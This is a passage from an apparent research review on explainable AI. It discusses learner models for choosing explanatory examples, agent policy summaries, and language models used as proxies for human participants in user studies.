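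I-CEE's formula does not quite match the hypercorrection effect, which should be strongest when a person is confidently wrong. If the simulated person gives the network's label a probability of 0.05 with or without the map, the person is confidently wrong, but the image scores 0 and I-CEE would not choose it. I-CEE also ranks the images individually and shows the highest-ranked ones, so several of them may illustrate the same point. The algorithm of Mozannar and colleagues avoids this by counting only what a new example adds to the previous ones.

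In the simulation with colored shapes, each simulated person learned to predict the network well from examples I-CEE chose for that person and poorly from examples it chose for the other person. With Bayesian teaching, it made little difference whose examples the person saw. Rong and colleagues take this as a sign that Bayesian teaching may not capture differences between people. However, they simulated the people with I-CEE's own learner model, which gave I-CEE an advantage.

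Rong and colleagues also ran simulations on three collections of real images. I-CEE usually did better than the alternatives on birds and traffic signs. On CIFAR-100, which contains small, blurry photographs, it did better than Bayesian teaching but worse than two methods designed to choose training data for computers. They suggest that the saliency maps for these images are too vague for I-CEE's score to work.

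### One set of examples for 50 people

The user study had 100 participants, half of whom saw examples from I-CEE and half from Bayesian teaching. Each person did one task with four species of auklet, a seabird, and another with four German traffic signs. They studied 20 images with saliency maps and the network's labels, then predicted how the network would label 15 new images.

On the traffic signs, fidelity was 11.5 percent higher with I-CEE (p = 0.007), and people also felt they understood the network better. On the birds, there was no significant difference overall. For the six birds the network mislabelled, fidelity was 46.3 percent with I-CEE and 40.3 percent with Bayesian teaching. Rong and colleagues see this as evidence that I-CEE helps with harder cases. But each group gave only about 300 answers on these birds, so a gap of 6 points could easily be due to chance. If the groups did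 equally well overall, the I-CEE group must have done about 4 points worse on the nine birds the network got right.

The difference between the tasks may be partly due to how well the learner model fitted. With the settings that Rong and colleagues chose, the model reproduced all of the simulated person's labels for traffic signs but only 63 percent of those for birds. I-CEE therefore had a much more accurate basis for choosing what to teach about the signs. Two tasks are too few to establish that the fit mattered, and the signs and birds differ in many other ways.

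This comparison also used a different version of Bayesian teaching from the one that Yang and colleagues tested. Yang and colleagues chose examples of two competing labels for each photograph that people had to judge. Rong and colleagues dropped the competing label, and everyone in a group studied the same 20 images before the test. They also trained the Bayesian learner on the labels of a simulated person who merged the four classes into two. This may be why its examples of traffic signs showed the important features of only two classes, which Rong and colleagues give as the reason people learned less from them. The result is good evidence that I-CEE's examples worked better than these, but weaker evidence against Bayesian teaching in general.

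The study also did not test whether tailoring explanations to each person helps. Rong and colleagues did not measure what each participant knew. They wanted participants to think like the simulated person for whom I-CEE had already chosen the examples, so everyone first studied images of the four classes sorted into two groups and wrote down how to tell the groups apart. All 50 people in the I-CEE group then saw the same examples. To test tailoring, researchers would have to estimate each participant's expertise and show some people examples chosen for them and others examples chosen for someone else, as in the simulation with colored shapes.

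Such a test would also have to include the time people spend labelling images before the teaching starts. I-CEE fits 64 expertise scores in both the bird and traffic-sign tasks, which could require many labels from each person. Rong and colleagues leave the problem of fitting these scores from only a few labels to future research. If measuring someone's expertise takes much longer than studying 20 images, people might learn more in the same time from a larger set of images shown to everyone.

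## Explaining an agent's policy by showing its behavior

An agent, such as a delivery robot or a program that plays a game, makes a series of decisions, and each one affects the situation it faces afterwards. This differs from a classifier, whose label for one image has no effect on which image comes next. The agent's *policy* is the rule that determines its action in every situation, or *state*. To explain a policy by example, a designer shows people some states along with the actions the agent took in them. People then have to predict what the agent will do in other states.

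Researchers call such a set of examples a *policy summary*. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it is meant to give people an overview of an agent's strengths and weaknesses from a limited number of informative sequences. Some methods choose which states to show by a rule of thumb, such as how much the choice of action matters in each state. Others choose them by modeling how people will generalize from what they see.

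Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, compared two models of how people learn an agent's policy from examples. In one, the learner works out what the agent is trying to achieve. In the other, the learner copies the agent's actions from similar states. When people had to predict medical treatments, most of them copied. When the task used a colored grid, more people described working out a goal than copying, but most descriptions were too vague to classify.

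For a learner M and a budget of k examples, Lage and colleagues look for the set T that maximizes

ρ(π̂(T, M), π*).

Here π* is the agent's policy, π̂(T, M) is the policy the learner would predict after seeing T, and ρ measures how similar the two are. The target inference is therefore the whole policy, and the method searches for the best set instead of drawing sets at random.

### Inferring a reward or copying an action

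Many agents choose actions to maximize a *reward*, a number that adds up over time. The reward-inferring learner reasons backward from the agent's behavior to its reward, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the color of the tile the agent is on. It looks for weights that would lead an agent to encounter each feature about as often as the real agent did in the examples. Many sets of weights may fit, so it chooses among them by assuming as little as possible beyond what the examples show. It then uses the chosen weights to plan, and predicts that the agent will take the action that leads to the most reward.

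The action-copying learner has no concept of reward. For each possible action, a state in the summary gets a score of 1 if the agent took that action there and 0 if it did not. Every other state gets an average of the other states' scores, weighted by similarity:

score(s) = Σ v(s, s′) score(s′) / Σ v(s, s′),

where v(s, s′) is the similarity between states s and s′. Suppose a patient's test results have a similarity of 0.6 to a case in which the agent gave a drug and 0.2 to a case in which it did not. If no other cases matter, the score for giving the drug is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so the learner predicts that the agent will give it. Unseen states also count in the average, so an action can spread along a chain of similar states.

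### Two conclusions from one detour

A small grid shows how the two learners can disagree. A robot starts in the bottom left square of a grid with two rows and three columns. Its destination is the bottom right square, and the square between them is mud. Each move carries a penalty of 1, and entering mud adds a further penalty. The robot goes up, right, right and down, taking four moves instead of two.

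Suppose the reward-inferring learner initially considers extra costs of 1, 3 and 5 equally likely. If mud added 1, the direct route would have cost 3 in total, less than the detour's 4, so the robot would have gone straight. It took the detour, which leaves 3 and 5.

If the mud is in the top middle square instead, the reward-inferring learner predicts that the robot will go right, along the clear bottom row. A copying learner who compares positions sees the robot in the same corner as before and predicts "up". From the top left square, this learner would copy "right" and expect the robot to walk into the mud. A copying learner who compares the surrounding squares would find no close match, so the prediction also depends on what the learner considers similar.

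The reward-inferring learner can also be unsure, for example when the mud is back in the bottom middle square and the grid has a third row on top and more mud in the center. Avoiding the mud then takes six moves, while the direct route costs 5 or 7, depending on the cost of mud, so the learner gives "up" and "right" a probability of 1/2 each. If the robot goes right, mud must cost 3, and the learner can predict the robot's route in every other layout. From the same move, the copying learner would learn only about similar layouts.

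Lage and colleagues choose examples for the reward-inferring learner by a general version of this reasoning. If the agent takes action a when it could have taken a′, the reward weights w must satisfy

w · (μ(a) − μ(a′)) ≥ 0,

where μ(a) is the total amount of each feature the agent can expect to encounter after taking a. In the original grid, going up leads to four moves and no mud, and going right leads to two moves and one mud square. With a weight of −1 for each move and −m for mud, the condition is −4 + 2 + m ≥ 0, so mud must cost at least 2. The algorithm adds examples until their conditions cover everything the full policy implies about the weights, or until it reaches the budget. For the copying learner, a different algorithm repeatedly adds the state that leaves the fewest wrong predictions about the remaining ones.

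### When the examples suit the other learner

Lage and colleagues ran simulations in three domains. One was a 9-by-9 grid with tiles in five colors, each worth a different reward between −100 and 100. Another was a small version of Pac-Man, with one food pellet and one ghost. The last was a simulator of HIV treatment, in which the agent sees six test results and decides whether to give each of two drugs.

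Each learner generally predicted the agent best from the examples chosen for it. The main exception was Pac-Man, where the reward-inferring learner did about as well with the examples chosen for the copying learner. With suitable examples, the reward-inferring learner was more accurate on the grid, where it could represent the agent's policy perfectly, and the copying learner was more accurate in the other two domains.

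The researchers then recruited 147 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk for the grid and HIV tasks, disguising the names of the disease, drugs and tests. Each person saw examples chosen for one of the learners (24 states on the grid or 12 in the HIV task), then predicted the agent's action in nine new states. The table compares people's fidelity with each learner's fidelity on the same nine questions.

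| | Grid, examples for copying | Grid, examples for reward inference | HIV, examples for copying | HIV, examples for reward inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying learner | 78% | 11% | 67% | 33% |
| Reward-inferring learner | 22% | 100% | 33% | 78% |
| People | 38% | 37% | 45% | 33% |
| Guessing | 20% | 20% | 25% | 25% |

In the HIV task, people resembled the copying learner. When asked how they had decided, 78 percent described comparing cases, and only one person described inferring what the treatment was for. People also did significantly better with the examples chosen for a copying learner.

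The benefit of matching may be smaller than these figures suggest, because Lage and colleagues selected questions on which the choice of examples strongly affected the learners' performance. On these nine questions, giving the copying learner the wrong examples lowered its fidelity from 67 to 33 percent. Over all the unseen HIV states, its fidelity dropped only from 89 to 76 percent.

The two sets of HIV examples also differed in form. The copying set showed 12 separate states, while the other set showed four runs of three consecutive states. Separate states may cover more kinds of patients, which could help people regardless of how they reason. The study did not test this with a group that saw randomly chosen examples.

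### Working out a goal on the grid

On the grid, 27 percent of participants described inferring a reward, for example that the agent was always heading for a blue square, and their fidelity was 66 percent. The 15 percent who described copying had a fidelity of 27 percent. This doesn't establish that reasoning about rewards caused the better predictions, because people described their method after the task, and someone who had failed to work out the goal could hardly have described it.

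Matching the examples to the way people reasoned made no difference on the grid, even for people who inferred a reward. If they had reasoned exactly like the reward-inferring learner, they would have scored 22 percent with one set of examples and 100 percent with the other. The two sets may have worked equally well because everyone saw the whole colored grid with the agent's actions marked as arrows, so people could join isolated steps into a path themselves.

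People also used features that neither learner had. Some thought the agent was heading for the center of the screen, although they had been told that only the colors mattered. In the HIV task, some compared the overall shapes of the bar charts of test results. Lage and colleagues conclude that a designer has to know which features people compare, as well as whether they copy the agent or infer its reward.

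### Teaching people how a car drives

In an earlier study, *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) compared several kinds of learner that infer rewards. They wanted to teach people how a simulated self-driving car weighs its distance from another car against considerations such as turning and changing speed. An aggressive car and a cautious one drive the same way on an empty road, so the researchers searched 21,216 traffic situations for those in which the car's behavior would reveal the most about this trade-off.

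Huang and colleagues' exact learner discards any set of weights for which the car's path was not the best one. A single example was enough to leave this learner with only the true weights, so a teacher who assumes such a learner shows just one. The approximate learners allow for people's imprecision. They keep a set of weights, or only lower its probability, if its best path is close enough to the one the car took. The researchers tried three definitions of "close": a similar reward, a similar position on the road, and the same maneuver, such as merging in front of the other car.

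The study had 161 participants after excluding people who failed an attention check. Each person picked the car's path from four options in six new situations and rated their confidence. People did best when taught with examples chosen for the learner that discards weights only if their best path is too far away on the road. They did better than people taught for the exact learner (p = 0.025), but Huang and colleagues singled out the best of the five learners after seeing the results, so this p-value overstates the evidence. People taught for that best learner also did not do significantly better than the 28 people who saw eight randomly chosen situations (p = 0.23).

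Learners that judged closeness by reward did worst, although the differences between the three definitions of closeness were not quite significant (p = 0.07). The reward-inferring learner that Lage and colleagues used makes the same calculation as one of these learners, so a learner that compares paths might have found more useful examples for the grid.

The driving study also found a problem that none of the learner models had predicted. People who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to think it always merged in front. They were worse at predicting merges behind another car than people who had seen neither. When Huang and colleagues added examples of the missing maneuvers to the examples chosen using the best learner model, people did better than with random examples (p = 0.049). Random examples that covered every maneuver did not produce a significant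 improvement (p = 0.159). The researchers took this as evidence that the learner model is useful, but they did not report a direct comparison between the two sets that covered every maneuver or correct for the number of tests, so the evidence is fairly weak.

### What depends on rewards and planning

Studies of classifiers have found some of the same problems. People used knowledge and features that the learner model lacked, and examples that supported only one answer made them too ready to expect it. A designer can address one-sided examples by showing cases with different labels for a classifier, or different maneuvers for an agent.

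People can predict an agent's behavior in a completely different layout only if the agent has a goal. In the mud example, one detour was enough to predict a route the robot had never taken. But this works only if the agent comes close to maximizing its reward, and if people know which features count and can plan ahead. Planning is easy on a small grid. In the HIV task, people would also have needed to know how each drug changes six test results, and Lage and colleagues had expected this to make inferring a reward harder.

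Rewards also make it possible to measure how serious a wrong prediction is. *Regret* is the reward the agent would lose by following the person's predicted route instead of its own. Suppose mud carries a penalty of 3. In the grid with three rows, the direct route has a total penalty of 5 and the six-move detour has a total of 6, so someone who predicts the detour has a regret of 1. With mud only in the top middle square, the direct route has a total penalty of 2 and the route through the mud has a total of 7, so someone who predicts the muddy route has a regret of 5. Fidelity would count both predictions as equally wrong.

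### Letting people ask their own questions

A system can let people choose some of the examples and use a learner model to choose the rest. *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents* (Qian and Unhelkar, 2022) describes such a system, called AI Teacher. Its learner model starts with 24 to 32 candidate policies, generated by rearranging the agent's reward weights among the features. After each example, the model updates the probability of every candidate by Bayes' rule. The system searches through possible sequences of examples, so it can choose an example that is useful mainly because of the examples that follow it.

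Twenty-four participants each learned about a rescue robot, a navigation robot and a recycling robot, using a different way of learning for each and seeing at most 25 example actions per robot. In one, called AI Teacher, the method of Huang and colleagues chose all the examples. In another, participants set up situations themselves and asked what the robot would do. In the third, they could divide the 25 actions between their own questions and AI Teacher's examples.

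People scored higher on average with the combined version than with the method of Huang and colleagues for all three robots (90 percent versus 68 percent for the recycling robot). However, the way people learned had no significant overall effect on their predictions (p = 0.17), and those who only asked their own questions did about as well as those who used the combined version. The study therefore provides no evidence that the learner model's examples added anything to what people could learn by asking.

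Participants had the most trouble with the navigation robot, even though it had only 400 possible states, compared with about 80,000 for the recycling robot. Qian and Unhelkar suggest that its behavior went against people's expectations, since it sometimes drove backward. Such an expectation is hard to represent by rearranging reward weights.

In the later *PPS* (2024), Qian, Huang and Unhelkar use short quizzes to estimate which candidate policies each person believes the agent follows, much as I-CEE was meant to estimate each person's expectations about images. To test the estimates, they described a robot's rule to 33 people in words and then inferred from 12 quiz answers which rule each person had in mind. The system identified the described rule for 12 people with the rescue robot but for only two with the navigation robot. Some of the failures may not be due to the system, because participants'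 answers matched the description only 9 times out of 12 for the rescue robot and 6 times out of 12 for the navigation robot.

In a second study, 30 students learned how a robot's behavior had changed after a software update. Half of them learned from examples based on their quiz answers. On questions about the robot's priorities, this half scored 88 percent for the rescue robot and 86 percent for the navigation robot, while the others scored 77 and 71 percent. The researchers call the improvement significant but give no p-values, and each group had only 15 people.

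### Correcting the learner model during teaching

A learner model can also go wrong during teaching. After the first mud example, an exact learner model rules out any mud penalty below 2. If a real person then sends the robot through the mud on a test to save two moves, that answer conflicts with every possibility left in the model.

*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) uses a model that can recover from this. It keeps a large sample of possible reward weights. Each example makes the weights that conflict with it less likely without discarding them, and a wrong test answer can make them likely again. The system then chooses another example to correct the apparent misunderstanding.

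The researchers tested this with 204 people and two simulated agents: a delivery robot that avoids mud and an agent that can pick up a skateboard to travel with less effort. The typical number of examples and tests was the same in every group.

| What people received | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Examples chosen in advance | 0.42 |
| The same approach, plus tests with the correct answers | 0.29 |
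| Tests, correct answers and further examples chosen with the updated model | 0.24 |

Only the difference between the top and bottom rows is significant (p = 0.027). Most of that difference had already appeared in the group that got tests and correct answers but no further examples. The result is good evidence for teaching that responds to people's mistakes, but it doesn't show how much the updated learner model contributed.

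*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) used examples from the same line of research and varied the tests. Some of the 39 participants only predicted the agent's route, some also explained their prediction, and some had to correct a wrong route and explain the error. The wrong routes came from common mistakes people made in an earlier study, so choosing them did not depend on an accurate learner model. The type of test did not significantly affect participants' predictions, either immediately or a day or so later, when 30 of them returned.

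The written explanations are more informative about the learner model. Of the 25 people who gave them, 15 mostly reasoned about features and their costs, and only two mostly copied earlier examples. Those who reasoned about costs also predicted the agent better than most of the others. Narayan sees this as support for assuming a reward-inferring learner, and it agrees with what Lage and colleagues found on their grid. However, the examples introduced the costs gradually, which may have encouraged people to think about them. Everyone also saw examples chosen for a reward-inferring learner, so the study can't show whether the two people who copied would have done better with different examples.

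A method in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) chooses examples according to the user's current beliefs about the agent's reward, but its designers tested it only in simulation. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to describe an agent's behavior in text, without modeling the reader. In its user study, 75.5 percent of participants preferred these descriptions to summaries that showed the agent's behavior. People may find a description clearer without being able to predict the agent any better, as happened with the language model's rules for heart recordings.

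## Language models and trained predictors in place of the human learner

The learner models in the studies of agents follow rules that researchers wrote, such as copying the action from a similar state or inferring a reward. Researchers can instead train a model to stand in for people, or ask a language model to answer as a participant would. These stand-ins often rank very different kinds of explanation roughly as people do. There is much less evidence that they can predict which of several similar sets of examples will teach a person best, as Bayesian teaching requires.

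### Training a student on explanations

*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) measures an explanation by how much it helps a second model, the student, learn to predict the target model. In the main test, the target model labels film reviews as positive or negative, and an explanation method marks the 10 percent of words that contributed most to each label. One student trains on the reviews, the labels and the marked words, and another trains only on the reviews and labels. Both then predict the target model's labels for new, unmarked reviews. The explanation's score is the percentage of labels the first student predicts correctly minus the percentage the second does.

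The final test leaves out the explanations because they could give the answer away. A useless method could mark the opening words of every positive review and the next few words of every negative one, and a student that saw the marks during the test would always be right. When the test left them out, training with these marks lowered one student's fidelity from 91.5 to 82.8 percent. Marking the words with the most weight in the target model's attention mechanism instead raised it to 93.9 percent, while marking the words LIME chose made almost no difference.

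A small experiment left unclear whether people share the student's preference. Pruthi and colleagues showed 30 crowdworkers 40 reviews with marked words, then asked them to predict the target model's labels for 20 new ones. Fidelity was 69 percent for people who had seen the attention words, 68 percent for LIME and 75 percent for words marked at random. With only about ten people per group, none of these differences was statistically significant. The student also trained on far more reviews, at least 1,000.

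### Checking whether an explanation contains the answer

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) train a model, the simulated user, to answer the question that human participants will be asked. They collect many examples of what a participant would see, including the explanation, together with the correct answers, then train the model on some of these examples and test it on the rest. A researcher can repeat this for each candidate explanation and try only the most promising ones on people.

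Chen and colleagues compared simulated users with people on three tasks: predicting a model's output, saying whether the output would rise if a certain feature increased, and detecting whether gaps in the training data had been filled with average values. The human results for the first task came from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal. Chen and colleagues ran the human studies for the other two themselves, with 20 people per condition.

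| Task | Explanation | Simulated user | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Predict the effect of a change | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Detect the data error | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

Large differences between explanations appeared in both columns, which supports using the method to discard explanations that don't contain the answer. But the simulated users were much more accurate than people. Chen and colleagues say their method measures only whether the information is there and leaves out the biases that affect how people use it. For example, a positive SHAP weight does not mean that raising the feature would raise the output. The simulated user had learned from the correct answers not to make this mistake, but people who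 saw SHAP weights may have made it. They were right less often than people without an explanation, although the difference was not significant.

A test with professional fraud analysts shows the same limits. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, found no significant difference between three explanation methods and a fraud score alone, either for simulated users or for analysts in an earlier study. This agreement is weak evidence that simulated users can stand in for analysts, because a test too insensitive to detect a difference would produce the same result. The simulated users also predicted the analysts' individual decisions no better than the fraud score did.

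### Asking a language model to take part

A language model needs no training for the particular task, because a researcher can describe the study to it in words. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) used language models to repeat a study in which people learned about an app that judged whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving or whether a chemical was safe. Some explanations gave the cause of a judgment, and others described what would have changed it. The best of seven language models reproduced six of the study's nine statistical results. The models did best when predicting the app's judgment and worst when rating their confidence.

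*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) extended this to five user studies and 14 multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. In the study closest to a test of fidelity, people had learned to predict whether someone was over the alcohol limit, which a known formula determines. The language models might have learned the formula in training, so Kenny and colleagues replaced it with an invented rule about five unnamed features. Each model was given five labelled cases and then predicted the labels of 300 new ones. For each of the five cases, the prompt also included a cause for the label, a changed version of the case with the opposite label, or neither, depending on the condition.

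The prompts first told the model to pretend to be a participant in a user study or a user of the system in question. They then presented the material as text and asked the model to explain its reasoning and give an answer in a fixed format. For a study in which health professionals had improved a diabetes classifier by editing its training data, some prompts also included an image of the data. The model had five attempts and saw the results of the earlier ones.

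Kenny and colleagues compared how people and language models ranked the explanations, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the two orders are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Original study | Order found with people, best first | Models with the same order | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the alcohol rule | Changed cases, causes, no explanation | 8 of 14 | 0.71 |
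| Judge incomes with AI advice | Similar cases, no advice, saliency | 4 of 14 | 0.67 |
| Improve a diabetes classifier | Data and model information, data only, model only | 6 of 14 | 0.57 |
| Decide whether to see a film | Six kinds of explanation | 0 of 14 | 0.76 |
| Change one's finances to get a loan | Smaller changes before larger ones | Not applicable | 0.51 |

GPT-5 mini came closest to people, with an average correlation of 0.88 over the five studies, and Gemma 3 27B was furthest away, with 0.31. The average over all models was 0.65.

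### How much a matching order shows

Three explanations can be ordered in six ways, so guessing would match the human order about twice in 14 attempts. The language models did better than that in all three studies with three conditions. However, the models probably learned from much of the same text, so their results aren't 14 independent tests. The loan study is also a weaker test than the others, because it checked only that the models, like people, were less willing to make larger changes. It didn't compare the models' ratings with people's ratings of the same plans.

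Some of the human orders are uncertain. In the alcohol study, accuracy was 63.6 percent with changed cases, 61.4 percent with causes and 59.0 percent with no explanation. The order might well change with new participants. Kenny and colleagues treat the human order as fixed, so their confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty.

They also work out when a language model will get the order right despite misjudging how well people do. Let μᵢ and μⱼ be people's average results with two explanations, and εᵢ and εⱼ the amounts by which the model's results differ from them. The order is certain to survive if

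|εᵢ − εⱼ| < |μᵢ − μⱼ|.

A language model can overestimate people's scores and still rank two explanations in the right order, as long as its errors differ by less than the human scores do. People scored 63.6 percent with changed cases and 61.4 percent with causes, a gap of 2.2 points. A model that scored 85 and 84 percent would still have the order right, because its errors of 21.4 and 22.6 points differ by only 1.2. If it scored 86 percent with causes, its errors would differ by 3.2 points and the order would be wrong. Small human differences are therefore the hardest to reproduce. In 26 comparisons between pairs of explanations, more models tended to agree with people when the human difference was larger.

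This is a problem for Bayesian teaching, which usually has to choose between explanations of the same kind. Two sets of four photographs may differ much less in their effect on people than a set of similar cases differs from a saliency map. None of the five studies tested whether a language model could rank such sets of photographs.

In one task, people used AI advice to infer someone's profession from a short biography. The language models were so accurate without advice that explanations could help them very little, and Kenny and colleagues left this task out of their main results. With the diabetes classifier, Claude 4.8 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet ranked the explanations mostly in the wrong order, although both had matched the human ranking exactly in the alcohol and income studies. A language model was used to review 420 of the responses, and it flagged 21 percent for contradicting numbers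 or rules in the prompt. But proposals with such errors set new records about as often as the others, so the errors don't seem to explain why some models ranked the explanations differently from people.

### Simulators that ignore the explanation

A language model can predict a classifier's labels well without learning anything from the explanation. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used language models to compare explanations of text classifiers, such as one that infers professions from biographies. The explanations listed words associated with patterns inside the classifier. They made no detectable difference when the language model could see the profession names, but clearly helped when labels such as "Class_0" replaced the names. The explanation methods ranked similarly across three language models, but Poché and colleagues acknowledge that there is no proof the ranking would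 be the same for people.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examined both versions of the test. With the real names visible, simulators reached a fidelity above 70 percent on several datasets before seeing any explanations or any of the classifier's answers. The classifier was wrong in half of the cases, so a simulator that always gave the true label would have scored 50 percent. To reach 70 percent, a simulator must have made at least 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed few of the simulators' predictions.

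Hiding the names created a different problem, because the most successful explanation revealed them, for instance by associating "Class_0" with the word "surgeon". This gave the simulator the label's meaning but no information about how the classifier assigned it.

People also answer with their own judgment when they predict an AI, so a simulator that does this is not necessarily a bad model of them. But it also has to change its answers when people would change theirs, and the 2026 experiments had no human participants to compare it with. In the study with 631 people, explanations changed quite a few answers, though not always for the better. A simulator that hardly responds to explanations would not have reproduced those changes.

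### A high correlation with large errors

A language model can also get an overall ranking nearly right but still predict the differences that matter poorly. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, used a study in which people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Its 15 conditions combined five subjects with three levels of certainty in the AI's wording. People relied on confident answers more than 80 percent of the time and on hesitant ones less than 15 percent. The subject had much less effect.

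The language model Qwen 72B ranked the 15 conditions much as people did, with a correlation of 0.87, but its estimates of the differences between subjects were off by 19.6 percentage points on average. Mistral Small had the lowest average error of the four models on these differences, at 8.3 points. Assuming that the subject made no difference would have given an error of 4.6 points, and Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the study with new people would give about 3.5. They tested older open models, so newer ones may do better, and the study was about reliance on answers rather than explanations. The results still show that a high correlation isn't enough, because one obvious influence, such as how confident an answer sounds, can produce most of it.

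When Kenny and colleagues reworded prompts without changing their meaning, GPT-5 mini's most common answer stayed the same in 148 of 150 cases. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) instead made small changes in wording that greatly changed the meaning. Language models' responses then differed notably from people's, even for a model trained on data from psychology experiments. Schröder and colleagues recommend checking language models against people for every new use.

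### The dispute over black-box learners

One advantage of these learners is their low cost. The main experiments in *ConSim* covered 24,560 combinations of settings and cost about $7. The same language model can also read a review, look at a chart and rate a loan plan, whereas a hand-built learner usually works for one type of explanation. The comparison model of saliency maps, for example, needs new drawings from people for every photograph. Researchers can also check a language model against existing user studies, as Kenny and colleagues did.

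Yang, Folke and Shafto object to black-box learners because nobody can predict where such a learner will differ from people, and the differences are hard to correct. They apply this criticism to the student models of Pruthi and colleagues, to earlier work on simulated users and to the neural network that served as the learner in their own group's 2021 study. They overstate the problem when they write that a black-box learner could not be used to produce better explanations. The teaching equation needs only the learner's probabilities, and the 2021 study did use its network to choose examples. A designer could still select examples this way, but would not know why they worked.

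The objection about new settings is stronger, and the results of Kenny and colleagues support it. Two Claude models matched people exactly in two studies and mostly failed in a third, so success in past studies doesn't guarantee success in the next. A hand-built model can also fail in a new setting, but researchers can get some warning by examining its assumptions. For example, the comparison model clearly won't work if people have no idea which part of an image to mark. With a language model, a researcher may discover the problem only by testing people.

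A language model may also have more knowledge than the people it stands in for. In the 2021 study, examples were most useful for categories that people did not know well. A language model that can already identify those categories would gain little from such examples and could rate them as useless. Prompting it to answer as a beginner might help, but researchers would have to check that it then makes the mistakes beginners make.

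A 2022 survey, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, takes a middle position. It considers replacing human evaluation unrealistic for now and calls for better models of how people think, but it encourages researchers to use approximate models for quick early tests. Kenny and colleagues likewise recommend language models as a complement to user studies.

### Using a language model in the teaching equation

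In the teaching equation, the language model would supply the learner's belief, P_L(Θ|x). For a photograph that a classifier has labelled "flagpole", a designer could show the language model the photograph and four labelled examples, then ask whether the classifier answered A, "flagpole", or B, "barn". For such questions, Wang and Hu take the model's probabilities of answering "A" and "B" and rescale them to add up to 1. They then repeat this with the options swapped and average the results, because models can favor one letter.

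Suppose the probability of "flagpole" is 0.9 in one order and 0.7 in the other, so the learner's average belief is 0.8. If two other teaching sets give 0.6 and 0.2, and all three sets have equal weight, the teacher model picks them with probabilities 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. If the designer can't read the learner's probabilities, they can ask it the question many times and count the answers, but they would need about 750 answers per set to reliably distinguish a belief of 0.60 from one of 0.65.

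The cost depends on how many sets the designer scores. The 2021 study scored a million sets for each of 150 photographs. Asking about each set with both orders of the options would take 300 million prompts, which would cost about $85,000 at the price per prompt in *ConSim*. The later study of natural adversarial images sampled 200 sets for each of 89 photographs, and scoring those the same way would cost about $10. Prompts with several photographs, or a more capable model, could cost much more.

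Checking the learner against people is harder. Researchers would need to show people sets of examples that the language model rates highly and sets that it rates poorly, both when the classifier is right and when it is wrong. The 2021 data would allow a first check, because its examples ranged from very helpful to misleading according to the original learner. The language model should predict people's answers better than a baseline that assumes the examples have no effect. Researchers would then need to test the chosen sets on new participants, because selecting the highest-scoring sets also favors those whose effect the model overestimates.

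Researchers have used a trained image network as the learner in Bayesian teaching with human participants, most notably in the 2021 study, where the network's scores did not identify which examples helped people predict the classifier's errors. Kenny and colleagues, Bombassei De Bona and colleagues and both papers led by Poché used language models to evaluate explanations, not to choose examples for people. Martí-Pérez and colleagues came closer to choosing examples this way in their study of time series, in which people saw written rules that had worked well for a language model. But nobody saw rules that had worked badly for it, so the study can't show whether the model's results predict which rules will help people.
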